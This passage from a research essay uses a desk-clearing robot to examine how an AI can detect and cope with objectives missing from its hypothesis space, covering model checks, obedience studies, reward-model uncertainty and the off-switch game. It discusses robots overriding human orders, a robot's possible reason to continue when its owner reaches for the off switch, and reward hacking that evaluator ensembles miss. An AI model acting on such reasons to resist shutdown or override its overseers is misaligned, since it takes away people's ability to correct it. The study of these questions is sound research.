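Designers could also subtract a penalty for changes that the robot can't undo. Suppose the desk has thirty sheets on it and the robot treats moving a sheet as irreversible, since it can't tell whether it has restored the order. The explicit terms favor clearing over asking by 5.4, so the robot asks if the penalty is above 0.18 per sheet and clears the desk otherwise. At a reserve of 10%, a penalty of 0.18 has the same effect as assuming that the owner loses 1.8 units under the missing objective for each sheet moved. But a fixed penalty doesn't grow when the residual credence does, so evidence that the list is wrong wouldn't make the robot more careful.

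A better reason to prefer reversible actions is that somebody may learn more later. Under the explicit hypotheses alone, recycling the papers scores 7.2 and boxing them scores 6.9. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the owner needs them for a reason not listed, and a 50% chance that, if so, somebody finds out in time to retrieve the box. Boxing is then better if losing the papers would reduce her utility by more than 6 units. If nobody would ever find out, keeping the papers retrievable would be worth nothing.

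An agent using this calculation can still act. The calculation works best when a reversible action is almost as good as an irreversible one, but it still requires an estimate of the loss.

### Whose judgment guides the robot

The table compares the rules at the desk.

| Rule | Choice | Can it rule out or tie every action? | Does it need a safe default? | What the designers supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
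| One utility for the unknown | Clear, if all actions are equally likely to lead to the unknown | No | No | u(x) |
| v* with a chance of surprise for each action | Depends on v* | No | No | v* and each ξ(a) |
| Maximin with a catch-all | Ask, with the limits above | Yes | Yes, an action with a limited downside | The limits |
| Pessimistic agent | Let the owner act first, if β is high enough | Yes, and then the mentor decides | Yes, the mentor | β, the priors and the mentor |
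| Penalty for irreversible changes | Ask, if the penalty is above 0.18 per sheet | Only if waiting is irreversible too | Usually, a state to preserve | The penalty and a measure of change |

The residual credence affects the robot's choice under some of these rules. Suppose the designers stipulate that, under the missing objective, asking is 60 units better than either clearing or stacking. The robot then clears the desk if its residual credence is below about 9% and asks if it is higher. A correction from the owner could raise the credence above that threshold and make the robot stop and ask, which seems right. But if the designers had stipulated that clearing was 60 units better, the same correction would strengthen the case for clearing.

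Stipulating these values in effect adds an objective to the list. A robot whose catch-all column contains −60 for clearing, −60 for stacking and 0 for asking makes the same choice as one with an explicit third objective, "leave the papers alone", with those scores and a credence of 0.1. The designers have guessed what owners tend to want when a robot misunderstands them. That guess may be good, but an owner might want something other than speed, neatness or untouched papers, and the robot still has no value for that possibility.

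Stipulating u(x) or v* is more objectionable than choosing the priors of explicit objectives by hand, because the owner's behaviour can correct a bad prior. An explicit objective predicts what she will do, whereas a stipulated value for the unknown makes no predictions about her. Designers can correct that value only by comparing it with the losses that omissions caused in earlier cases. Without records of those losses, it reflects the designers' own caution or curiosity.

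Cohen and Hutter's agent shows this most clearly, because it seems to need no stipulated value. Its class also contains an optimistic model that matches the true model until E happens and then predicts the maximum reward forever. Past evidence fits this model as well as it fits the pessimistic one, but the agent ignores it because it plans only for the worst model. Cohen and Hutter adapted this rule from an earlier agent, by Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter, that plans for the best model to encourage exploration. Two agents with the same credences about every unprecedented event could therefore differ in whether they avoid such events or seek them out.

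## Detecting that no available objective explains the human's behaviour

The desk robot can calculate how probable its owner's behaviour is under speed and under neatness, but not under the catch-all. If both objectives keep predicting badly, the robot has reason to suspect its list. It has to look at the likelihoods themselves, because the posterior doesn't show that both objectives are predicting badly.

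### Checking a model against its own predictions

Statisticians call this model checking. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) contrasts an idealised Bayesian agent, which is certain that one of its hypotheses is exactly true, with a working statistician, who lacks that certainty. The statistician fits a model, simulates data from it and looks for differences between the simulated data and the real data.

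Gelman and Shalizi's example is a study of income and voting in the United States. The first model let some states be more Republican than others, but assumed that income had the same effect in every state. Graphs showed that this model fitted the data badly. A model that let the effect vary showed a much larger gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. Gelman and Shalizi never calculated the probability that either model was true.

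The desk robot could do something similar. Suppose it stacks 20 sheets, one at a time, and the owner puts five back. If the owner wanted neatness, each sheet would have a 0.05 probability of being put back, so the robot should expect about one correction. If the corrections are independent, the chance of five or more is about 0.3%, and it would be smaller still if the owner wanted speed.

The robot has to decide in advance what to count, because almost any behaviour is improbable if described in enough detail. The exact path of the owner's hand would have a tiny probability under every objective, including the right one. The 0.3% measures only how surprising the corrections are if the list is complete. To get the probability that the list is complete, the robot would also need the catch-all's prior and likelihood.

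*Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (2026) describes several measures of this kind. George Box's 1980 measure compares the data with the model's predictions before fitting, while later versions use its predictions after fitting. Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019) point out in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* that the later versions fit and test the model on the same data, which can make the results unreliable. Their method tests the model on data held back from the fitting.

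### A robot that obeys until its model passes

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) built a check into a robot that takes orders. At each step, a person orders an action and the robot decides whether to obey. People sometimes give bad orders, so a robot that infers the person's objective from many orders can do better than one that always obeys. The average extra reward it earns is called its autonomy advantage. This advantage is never negative if the robot's model is right and it acts on its average estimate of the objective.

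In the simulations, the person's objective gives random weights to ten features, and each step offers ten actions with random feature values. The person follows the Boltzmann model with as much noise as the desk robot's owner. (Milli and colleagues divide by β instead of multiplying by it, so their value of 2 corresponds to 0.5 here.) Milli and colleagues then gave the robot too many or too few features.

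A robot whose model had unnecessary features still did better than an obedient one, and its advantage eventually reached the maximum because it could learn that the extra features didn't matter. Until then, it was more obedient than a robot with the right model. A robot whose model was missing features was less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than if it had followed orders. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

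Their check for missing features uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the objective that makes the observed orders most probable, regardless of any prior. (The designers have to cap the size of the weights, because otherwise larger weights always fit slightly better.) If any objective in the hypothesis space recommends a given order, the estimate fitted to that order alone will recommend it too. Frequent disagreement between the orders and the objectives fitted to them therefore suggests that the space is missing something.

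The robot obeys for the first B orders. It treats each order oᵢ as if it were the first, fits an objective θ̂ᵢ to it alone, and checks whether that objective would have led it to follow the order:

Õ = (1/B) Σ 1[the action a that maximises θ̂ᵢ · φᵢ(a) is oᵢ]

Here φᵢ(a) is the list of feature values for action a in round i, and the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The designers choose a small number ε. If Õ is below 1 − ε, the robot keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts acting on the objective it has inferred from all the orders so far.

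Suppose the desk robot considers every mixture of speed and neatness with non-negative weights. Clearing the desk is best under some mixtures and stacking the papers is best under others, but leaving the papers is never best, because clearing scores higher on both speed and neatness. If four of the first ten orders are to leave the papers, Õ is 0.6 and the robot stays obedient.

Milli and colleagues tested the check with ten initial orders. The robot that used it earned more than the one that didn't when features were missing, and did equally well when none were. The result of the check depends on how often the person orders an inexplicable action by mistake. The β the robot assumes doesn't affect the result, because a wrong β only rescales the fitted weights and leaves the best action the same.

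However, the check can easily miss an omission. In these simulations, a robot with nine of the ten features would always pass, because ten random points in nine dimensions are the corners of a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle), so the robot can find weights that make any given action best. The check also covers only ten orders. If the robot can't explain one order in ten on average, it still has a 35% chance of seeing no such order before it stops obeying. It never repeats the check after that, so it won't notice an objective that starts to matter later.

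The check also works only if the robot ignores its prior. A robot that uses its prior may reject the human's first order even if its features are complete, so a rejection would no longer point to a missing feature.

### Inferring how well the list explains the person

A robot can also judge by degrees how well it understands someone. Bobu and colleagues developed a method in 2018 for robots that people correct by pushing them. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended it to demonstrations. Instead of fixing β in the Boltzmann model, the robot infers it together with the objective:

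P(θ, β | D) ∝ P(D | θ, β) P(θ, β)

Bobu and colleagues call β the robot's situational confidence. If one objective explains the behaviour well, the probability concentrates on that objective with a high β, but if none does, the most probable β is low for all of them. The weights in θ must have a fixed overall size, because doubling them and halving β would leave every prediction the same.

Suppose the desk robot ignores the catch-all, assigns probability 2/3 to speed and 1/3 to neatness, and sees the owner leave the papers alone three times. With β fixed at 0.5, the probability of leaving them each time is 0.016 under speed and 0.027 under neatness. Both objectives make the behaviour unlikely, but neatness makes it less unlikely, so the probability of neatness rises from 33% to 71%.

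Now let β be either 0.5 or 0, with equal prior probability. At β = 0 the owner chooses at random, so she leaves the papers with probability 1/3 whichever objective she has. The three observations raise the probability that β is 0 above 99.9%, but the probability of neatness stays at its prior value of 33%. This is because the observations are equally likely under every objective at β = 0, so the likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule.

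That prevents the robot from learning something false, but its prior tells it to clear the desk, which the owner has just declined to do three times. Ignoring her behaviour is therefore not always the cautious choice. Bobu and colleagues suggest different responses for different settings:

- A robot that shares a task with someone can stop and ask if the most probable β is below a threshold for every objective.
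- A robot that is assisting someone can dismiss a correction it can't explain and continue with its task.
- A robot that plans under uncertainty can average over β, which gradually discounts poorly explained input, or multiply each objective's cost by its β, so that the objectives it is surest about count most.

The method still assigns a likelihood to a stand-in for the catch-all, random choice. That likelihood is 1/3 because the robot distinguishes three actions, and it would be 1/10 if the robot distinguished ten. Random choice may also explain the behaviour poorly. An owner who chose at random would leave the papers alone ten times in a row only about once in 59,000 tries, yet the robot would keep favouring that explanation because speed and neatness explain the behaviour even less well.

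### Experiments with a robot arm

In the demonstration study, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were motion efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It compared 19 ways of weighting them, each with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What it inferred |
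|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right objective, with high confidence, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low confidence in every objective |
| The same, from another starting position | No | High confidence in avoiding the laptop from some demonstrations, low confidence in everything from others |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right objective from all 12 together |

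The first two results are what the method should produce. In the third task, some of the paths that led away from the person's body also led away from the laptop. The robot could explain those paths with a feature it had, so it became confident in the wrong objective.

In the fourth task, the robot's list was complete, but people's demonstrations made it look inadequate. The robot added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the best demonstration would have lowered the cup immediately and then moved it just above the tabletop. Most people lowered it gradually, which seemed more natural to them, and the robot counted the difference as error.

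Physical corrections need a faster method, because the robot has to respond while the person is still pushing. It compares the actual push, u, with the gentlest push, u*, that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, λ is the weight on effort, and ‖u‖² is the squared size of the push. With k = 7, λ = 1 and ‖u‖² = 10, the estimate is 3.5 if the gentlest push has a squared size of 9, but only 0.5 if it has a squared size of 3. For example, someone who pushes the arm sideways may also lower it slightly. That is an inefficient way to lower it, so the person probably wanted something else. The robot then scales its learning by the probability that its features explain the push.

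To estimate that probability, the researchers recorded another 12 people correcting particular features, then ran the inference with and without that feature. Estimated confidence was significantly higher when the robot had the feature (p = 0.0017, the chance of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect). The recordings gave the robot a distribution of β̂ for corrections it couldn't explain, which is in effect a likelihood for "none of my features". Like the manufacturer's records of failed lists, this likelihood comes only from omissions that somebody already knew about.

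Another 12 participants then corrected the robot during four tasks. It carried the cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two, and it had the relevant feature in only one task of each pair. The researchers compared the new method with one that treats every correction as meaningful. When the feature was missing, the new method brought the features of the robot's path significantly closer to those of the desired path (p = 0.001), and its weights shifted less (p = 0.0025). When the feature was present, neither measure differed significantly between the methods.

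Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but no significant difference in how well the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted. This makes sense because the method only keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson, and the robot can't learn the right one until the missing feature is added. The study was small, and the researchers told participants what to aim for, so it doesn't show how well the method handles people's own preferences.

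### Rich hypothesis spaces and ambiguous evidence

A larger hypothesis space is less likely to omit the true objective, but it makes an omission harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem, because some objective in a rich space will explain almost any single demonstration. More demonstrations help only if they vary enough that no wrong objective can explain them all. A hundred demonstrations in which the cup moves away from both the person and the laptop would still support the wrong objective.

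Designers can also ask for less ambiguous evidence. A push on a robot's arm changes many features at once. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), people instead change the robot's surroundings while its motion stays fixed, so only the object they moved can explain the correction. This identifies which object matters, but not necessarily why.

Other recent work looks at how much demonstrations vary. According to *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a feature varies little across demonstrations if people consistently optimise it, and varies widely if they haven't shown clearly what they want. The robot names the unclear features in ordinary language and asks for demonstrations that address them. *Asking Smarter Questions* uses this variation to correct the robot's beliefs and to direct people's attention when the robot asks which of two options they prefer.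 Both methods find unclear features among those the robot already measures. The desk robot doesn't measure the order of the papers, so it could never find that feature this way.

### Missing objectives and human error

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that low confidence can also mean that the robot's model of human behaviour is wrong. If the robot knows only that a person's orders fit its objectives badly, it can't tell whether to trust her less or more. Milli and colleagues found that a robot with the right features eventually gains most from acting on its own judgment when the person makes many mistakes. A robot that lacks features, however, may do better to obey.

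Repeated observations can help reveal a missing objective because it tends to leave a pattern, while random mistakes are scattered. Gelman and Shalizi recommend checking for patterns in variation that a model treats as noise. For example, clumsiness is a poor explanation if the owner returns ten different sheets to their exact places.

But people also make consistent mistakes, as the shoppers may have done when they favoured the stockings on the far right. The robot would also need its camera images to detect the pattern. It would often learn more by asking the owner whether she meant to put the sheet back there.

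### What current methods detect in reward models

Reward models for language models also get cases they can't judge, and looking for unfamiliar inputs is one way to find them. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to compare pairs of answers and measured how far each new pair was from the training data. Pairs that were too far away went to DeepSeek-R1, a slower language model that reasons before it chooses.

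On RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the better answer, accuracy rose from 87.3% to 91.6% when the reward model handed off 42.5% of the pairs. Handing off the same number at random gave 89.1%. On the harder RM-Bench, handing off 44.1% of the pairs raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for a random selection.

These results show that the method finds cases where the reward model is likely to be wrong, but the method doesn't test the hypothesis space, because its measure of distance never compares the model's predictions with people's choices. Suppose the people who rated the training answers never checked whether the cited sources existed. A new answer with invented sources could closely resemble the training data, so the model would score it with high confidence. *RewardUQ*, which compares several ways to measure uncertainty in reward models, notes that the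 theory behind this uncertainty is still under-explored.

Disagreement among reward models has a similar limitation. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models built from the same pretrained model tend to overrate the same answers, while those with different pretraining agree less. Varied pretraining therefore helps, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the scores alone can't reveal an error all the models share.

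Their proof writes the score from model j as the answer's true quality plus an error, rⱼ = q + eⱼ. Let h be an amount that varies from answer to answer and averages zero. Adding h to q and subtracting it from every eⱼ changes neither the scores nor the disagreement between them. For example, if three models each give an answer 8, its true quality may be 8, or it may be 3 with an error of 5 in all three scores.

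Telling these cases apart requires either further assumptions or outside evidence about quality. A single outside measure isn't enough, because random noise in that measure looks exactly like an error that the models share. Afrin and Shihab propose two measures that work in different ways, such as a program that checks answers exactly and a separate model that judges them.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) describes a test of the hypothesis space itself. Standard reward-model training assumes that each answer has a single score, and that the difference between two scores gives the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that people prefer one answer to the other. The log-odds must then sum to zero around any cycle of comparisons. If people choose A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.6 each time, the log-odds are about 0.41 per comparison and sum to 1.22, so no set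 of scores can fit these choices.

Xing applied the test to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two language models, and assigned scores to the models rather than to individual answers. After removing ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 32 models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). The best set of scores lost only about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison after correcting for noise, so the scores' failure to explain the votes was detectable but small.

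This test rejects every objective that gives each language model one score, including those nobody has thought of, and it needs no likelihood for the catch-all. But the votes came from many people and covered many kinds of question, and pooling them can create cycles even if each voter is consistent. Xing suggests that people may also examine some comparisons more carefully than others, which would again be a fault in the model of human behaviour rather than a missing objective. Choices alone can't separate these explanations. Xing proves this for reward, attention and default habits.

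Passing the test also wouldn't show that the scores measure what people want. If voters consistently favour concise answers out of habit, a single set of scores can represent their choices perfectly, even if they would choose differently after reading more carefully.

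## When it pays to look for missing objectives

A robot that suspects its list of possible objectives is incomplete can look for the missing one before it acts, for example by interviewing the owner or calling in an engineer. This takes time and tries people's patience, so the robot should search only if it expects the benefit to outweigh these drawbacks.

### The value of asking first

Irving J. Good proved in 1967 that gathering free evidence before acting never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. Suppose the desk robot ignores the catch-all and gives speed a credence of 2/3 and neatness 1/3. Clearing the desk then has an expected utility of 8. If a note on the desk reveals which of the two the owner wants, the robot can read it and then clear the desk for speed, with a utility of 10, or stack the papers for neatness, with a utility of 9. Reading the note first therefore raises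 the expected utility to about 9.7, a gain of about 1.7.

In general, if e stands for a possible finding and a for an action,

Σ P(e) maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ maxₐ Σ P(e) EU(a | e)

On the left the agent chooses after seeing the evidence, and on the right it chooses before. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that has seen the evidence can still do what it would have done without it. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, note some exceptions. Evidence can hurt an agent if other people react to its having the evidence, or if its probabilities are imprecise, as they are for a robot that uses an interval for its reserve.

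Now suppose the robot includes the catch-all again, with residual credence r, and plans to clear the desk. If there is a missing objective, a short interview with the owner would uncover it with probability d, and the best action under that objective would beat clearing the desk by g on average. The interview is then worth at least r × d × g, and the robot should hold it if this is more than the utility lost by holding it.

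Suppose the interview is certain to succeed and reduces value by 0.5 units. At a reserve of 10%, it is worthwhile when g, the average gain over the robot's current plan, is above 5 units. At a reserve of 1%, g has to be above 50. If a correction has raised the reserve to 65%, a g of 0.8 is enough. When the robot had to leave the papers on the desk to ask, asking was worthwhile at a reserve of 10% only if the advantage was 54 units. The threshold is much lower here because the robot asks and then does the job.

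The robot also knows that g can't be negative. Whatever the missing objective is, the best action under it scores at least as well as clearing, so objectives that favour clearing can't cancel out those that oppose it. The size of g is harder to find. The robot might be able to estimate it from the manufacturer's records, but it would still need a common unit for objectives that nobody has described.

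### Splitting an option into finer ones

Good's theorem is about learning facts when the agent's options and values are fixed. London and Mohseni prove a counterpart for agents who are still working out what they value. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and argue over how to share it. After some thought, they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. The option "divide the orange" had covered several arrangements, and giving the seeds to the arborist and the rind to the baker suits both better than an ordinary split.

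Formally, an agent takes an option A that it currently ranks highest and splits it in two by a distinction it had not considered. It doesn't yet know what the distinction will be, but it has a probability distribution over what the split will reveal: the utilities of the two parts, u₁ and u₂, and the share q of A's probability that belongs to the first part. London and Mohseni make two main assumptions:

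- The refinement reflection principle: the present utility of A equals the average utility that the agent expects A to have after the split, so U₀(A) = E[q u₁ + (1 − q) u₂]. This resembles awareness reflection, but for utilities.
- Refinement uncertainty: the agent gives some positive probability to u₁ and u₂ being different.

The expected utility of the best option after the split is therefore strictly higher than U₀(A). An agent that chooses A unsplit gets a weighted average of the expected utilities of its two parts. An agent that splits A first can choose the better part, whose expected utility is above that average whenever the two values differ and both have some weight.

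Suppose clearing the desk is worth 8, and the robot is deciding whether to think about two different ways of clearing it. It assigns probability 0.6 to finding that both ways are worth 8, and 0.4 to finding that one is worth 10 and the other 6. Weighted equally, the two ways still have an average value of 8, as the reflection principle requires. But the robot would choose the better way, so its expected utility after thinking is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 10, or 8.8.

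The answer is different under London and Mohseni's own definition of an option's value. They multiply the option's probability by its utility, since agents in their framework have credences about what they themselves will do. Suppose the robot is 80% sure that it will clear the desk, and it finds by thinking that the two ways do differ.

| Option | Probability | Utility | Probability × utility |
|---|---|---|---|
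| Clear the desk | 0.8 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Clear it the better way | 0.4 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Clear it the worse way | 0.4 | 6 | 2.4 |

The best option's utility rises from 8 to 10, but its product falls from 6.4 to 4. The products of the two parts add up to the product of the original option, so when both utilities are positive, each part has a smaller product than the original. The definition therefore penalises an option just for being described in more detail. It also counts the robot's confidence that it will do something as a reason to do it. The theorem and its proof use only utility, so the result still holds, but anyone who applies the theory should ignore the product.

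Thinking also has a cost. London and Mohseni show that when each split is expected to gain less than the last, the agent should continue as long as the next expected gain is at least as large as the cost. If successive splits gain 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 units and each costs 0.3, the robot should make two and stop, for a net gain of 0.6. But gains don't always shrink. In the Pitman–Yor urn, one discovery makes another more likely, so a robot that stops after the first split with a low gain may miss better ones.

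Splitting can also remove the need to weigh one value against another. Clearing the desk is better for speed, and stacking is better for neatness. If the robot finds a way of clearing that scores 10 on both, perhaps by sliding the squared-up papers into a tray, it no longer needs to know which the owner wants. London and Mohseni prove that such a discovery has a positive probability if the agent's expectations allow for it, though the probability may be tiny. The tray could still be a bad choice if the catch-all hypothesis is true.

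### Predicting a discovery without the concept

The theorem requires the agent to have a probability distribution over what a split will reveal. This distribution is over numbers, so the agent can have one without knowing which objectives it will find. Someone who has often improved a plan by thinking for an hour can expect to improve the next one without knowing what they will think of. Likewise, the robot's manufacturer could record how much utilities changed after an engineer's visit in earlier homes, and use those records to estimate the distribution.

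But the distribution depends on who does the refining. The desk robot can split "clear the desk" by how long it takes or how many sheets remain, but not by whether the papers stay in order. London and Mohseni assume that every finer description already belongs to a complete set of propositions, which the agent has not explored yet. That is reasonable for the arborist, who understands the difference between seeds and rind as soon as somebody mentions it. The robot would first need a new feature, so it should not expect thinking longer to help with this, even if it expects a visit from an engineer to help a lot.

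The theorem also measures the gain by the agent's own utilities. The robot might discover a way of clearing the desk that is faster than the old one but mixes up the papers more thoroughly. This would count as a gain under the theorem because the robot's own utilities rate it higher.

London and Mohseni extend their model to actions that nobody has considered by adding a catch-all option, "some other act". Discovering a new act then splits that option. The proof depends on the agent being able to choose the better part, as a robot can with newly discovered acts. It doesn't cover unconsidered objectives, because a robot can't choose what its owner wants.

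Suppose the catch-all consists of two equally probable objectives, order and quiet, and the robot is certain that one of them is true. Clearing the desk scores 1 under order and 9 under quiet, while leaving the papers and asking scores 9 under order and 1 under quiet. Each action averages 5, and still does after an engineer describes both objectives to the robot, so the description alone gains nothing. If the robot then learns which objective is true, it can get 9. The 4 extra units come from evidence, as in Good's theorem, although the robot could not have interpreted the evidence without the description. The guarantee is therefore weaker for objectives than for acts. A free search for objectives never lowers expected utility, but it raises expected utility only if some possible finding would change what the robot does.

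### People who teach a missing feature

Robots have already learned new features from people. In feature-expansive reward learning, which Bobu and colleagues developed for a robot arm, the search begins when someone pushes the arm and the robot's existing features explain the push poorly. The robot then stops and asks for feature traces, in which the person moves the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to a place where it is absent, such as from directly above a laptop to a comfortable distance away.

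The robot trains a small neural network to give each position on a trace a higher value than the positions after it. The probability that position s has more of the feature than position s′ is modelled as

exp(φ(s)) / [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))]

where φ is the feature being learned. Every pair of positions on a trace supplies a comparison, so a trace with 39 positions, the average in the experiments, supplies 741. The network also learns to give all the starting points similar values, and likewise all the end points. The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, goes back to the push it could not explain, and uses it to adjust the weights. This counts old evidence in favour of a new hypothesis, but there is little danger of overfitting, since the robot learned the feature from the traces and not from the push.

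Bobu and colleagues compared this method with one that learns a reward directly from demonstrations of the whole task. In three tasks with one missing feature each, rewards learned from traces were closer to the true reward, regardless of how much data the two methods had. In a separate test, twelve people taught three features to a simulated arm, using ten traces for each feature. Their features were on average less accurate than an expert's, though not significantly, and far more accurate than untrained ones.

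In this method the person supplies the concept. But the researchers told participants which features to teach, so the study doesn't show whether people can identify what is missing after their own corrections fail. Bobu and colleagues also note that a feature such as comfort may be too abstract to teach by moving the robot's arm. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method and also covers a setting in which the person teaches each feature separately before demonstrating the task. There the person has to know in advance which features matter, because the robot has no unexplained corrections to signal that one is missing.

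A robot's designers limit what anyone can teach it, because they choose the measurements from which it builds its features. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* includes a test in which a robot should avoid a laptop only while carrying an open cup. The original method received objects' positions but not their properties, so it learned the same feature for open and closed cups. Two of the new models almost eliminated the error for closed cups, but only after the researchers gave them a list of properties such as "open", "fragile" and "hot".

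### States that the environment reveals

*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that starts out aware of only some of the states it could be in and discovers others by arriving in them. The agent has no estimate of how much reward to expect in a new state, so it uses the average of its estimates for the states it knows. Its first action there is the one with the highest average value across the states it knows.

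Zhu and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total reward that the agent loses compared with the best possible policy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they prove that with high probability the regret grows no faster than

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and T the number of episodes. The algorithm they built on, which knows every state from the start, has the same bound without the last term. For large T the bound grows with the square root of T, so with 100 times as many episodes, the bound on the average loss per episode falls to about a tenth.

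The proof relies on strong assumptions. Unknown states must, with high probability, be worth no more than the average known state. Every action must also have at least a minimum probability of taking the agent from any state to any other in a single step. For 10,000 episodes of ten steps and a 5% allowed chance of failure, that minimum is about 0.4%, which limits the environment to 244 states. Under these conditions, the agent will probably come across any given state within its first 100 episodes without searching for it.

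The desk robot has no similar way to discover a missing objective. An agent that enters a new state can tell that it is new and starts receiving rewards there, but the robot could clear desks for years without noticing that the order of the papers mattered. The averaging rule wouldn't help either. If the robot scored an unknown objective by averaging speed and neatness, clearing would get 7, stacking 7.5 and asking 2, which only repeats the preferences it already has from the listed objectives.

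### Hypotheses proposed by a language model

Several recent systems get new hypotheses from a language model. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a person types a correction to a robot arm's behavior, such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model checks whether the robot's current features cover the correction. If they don't, the model names a new feature and writes code to compute it. It may then broaden the feature, for example from laptops to all electronic devices, and remove features it classifies as irrelevant.

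The researchers tested the system on seven navigation problems and scored the robot's behaviour from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). The system scored between 0.91 and 1.00, while one that could only add features scored between 0.59 and 1.00. Twelve people who corrected a simulated arm rated the system significantly better than the add-only one at understanding their intent (p = 0.006).

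The person supplies the complaint here, and the language model turns it into a concept. This works well for widely shared preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, but the researchers report that it fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. An owner might, for example, stack her papers by how urgent they feel. Removing features is also risky, because a language model that wrongly judges a feature irrelevant creates a new gap in the robot's hypothesis space.

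*Robots That Know What to Ask* gives a language model a smaller role. The researchers supplied eight features, including the robot's distance from an apple and from a fork. The model picked out the ones that a typical person would consider necessary, but it could not add new features.

In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) let the whole list of candidate goals change during a conversation. A shopper may begin with "buy cake ingredients", then specify a vanilla cake for twelve, then rule out dairy. After each exchange, a language model proposes sets of goals in ordinary language and drops unlikely ones. It ranks the rest by comparing them two at a time and keeping a record of wins and losses. Ma and colleagues don't claim that the method is optimal or that it converges on the right goals.

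They also tested the ranking by itself, on 30 multiple-choice questions with five possible answers. When the candidates included rewordings of the correct answer, the pairwise method always chose one of those rewordings. When the language model had to generate ten candidates from the question alone, accuracy fell to 33%, about the same as for simpler methods. The test is small and isn't about preferences, but it suggests that thinking of the right hypothesis can be much harder than recognising it. If an interview at the desk found a missing objective only a third of the time, g would have to be above 15 instead of 5 for the interview to be worthwhile.

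A robot can also use its uncertainty about goals to decide when to ask. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a kitchen robot that infers what someone is cooking from their actions and from remarks such as "I want something healthy". A language model proposes the possible dishes and scores them. The robot asks a question if

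−Σ p(g) log p(g) > C × log n

where p(g) is now the probability of dish g, n is the number of candidate dishes and C is the cost of interrupting. The left side is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest, at log n, when all the candidates are equally probable. C is high just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, so that the robot doesn't pester the cook.

In 967 simulated sessions, the robot caused 4.9 unnecessary steps per session without questions and 4.1 with them, or 3.1 with a larger language model. Other methods caused between 11 and 14. The robot asked roughly two questions per session. When Ghose and colleagues gave it the full list of 30 recipes, the unnecessary steps fell from 4.1 to 1.6, so having to generate the possibilities added 2.5 steps per session. The recipes were ordinary salads, stews and smoothies, which a language model is likely to think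 of, so a cook with an unusual private goal would be a harder test.

The rule for asking measures uncertainty only among the dishes that the language model has proposed, so if the model proposes a single wrong dish, the entropy is zero and the robot never asks. A catch-all would help. With 90% on the proposed dish and 10% on "something else", the entropy is 47% of its maximum, so the robot would ask whenever C was below 0.47. But entropy doesn't measure what is at stake. With the same probabilities, a desk robot using this rule would be as ready to interrupt its owner about the colour of a folder as about the exhibits for tomorrow's trial.

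## Deference to people because the true objective may be missing

The desk robot can ask its owner what she wants and then do something else. If she tells it to stop or reaches for its off switch, a robot that trusts its own estimate of her objective may have a reason to carry on. Some researchers have hoped that uncertainty about her objective would remove this reason. If the robot thinks its estimate could be wrong and that she knows better, it should defer, which means letting her instruction override its estimate.

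### Why an uncertain robot accepts an off switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this hope into a small model. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know its utility, U, for the person it serves. It can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. A rational person allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. Compared with the better of acting and switching itself off, a robot that waits therefore gains

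Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the robot's average over the values it considers possible. The gain is never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, uses the example of an assistant that might book a hotel for a user. If the booking's utility is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, booking at once is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18, because there is a 60% chance that the user approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. As the assistant becomes more confident, the gain from asking falls from 8 to 0.5.

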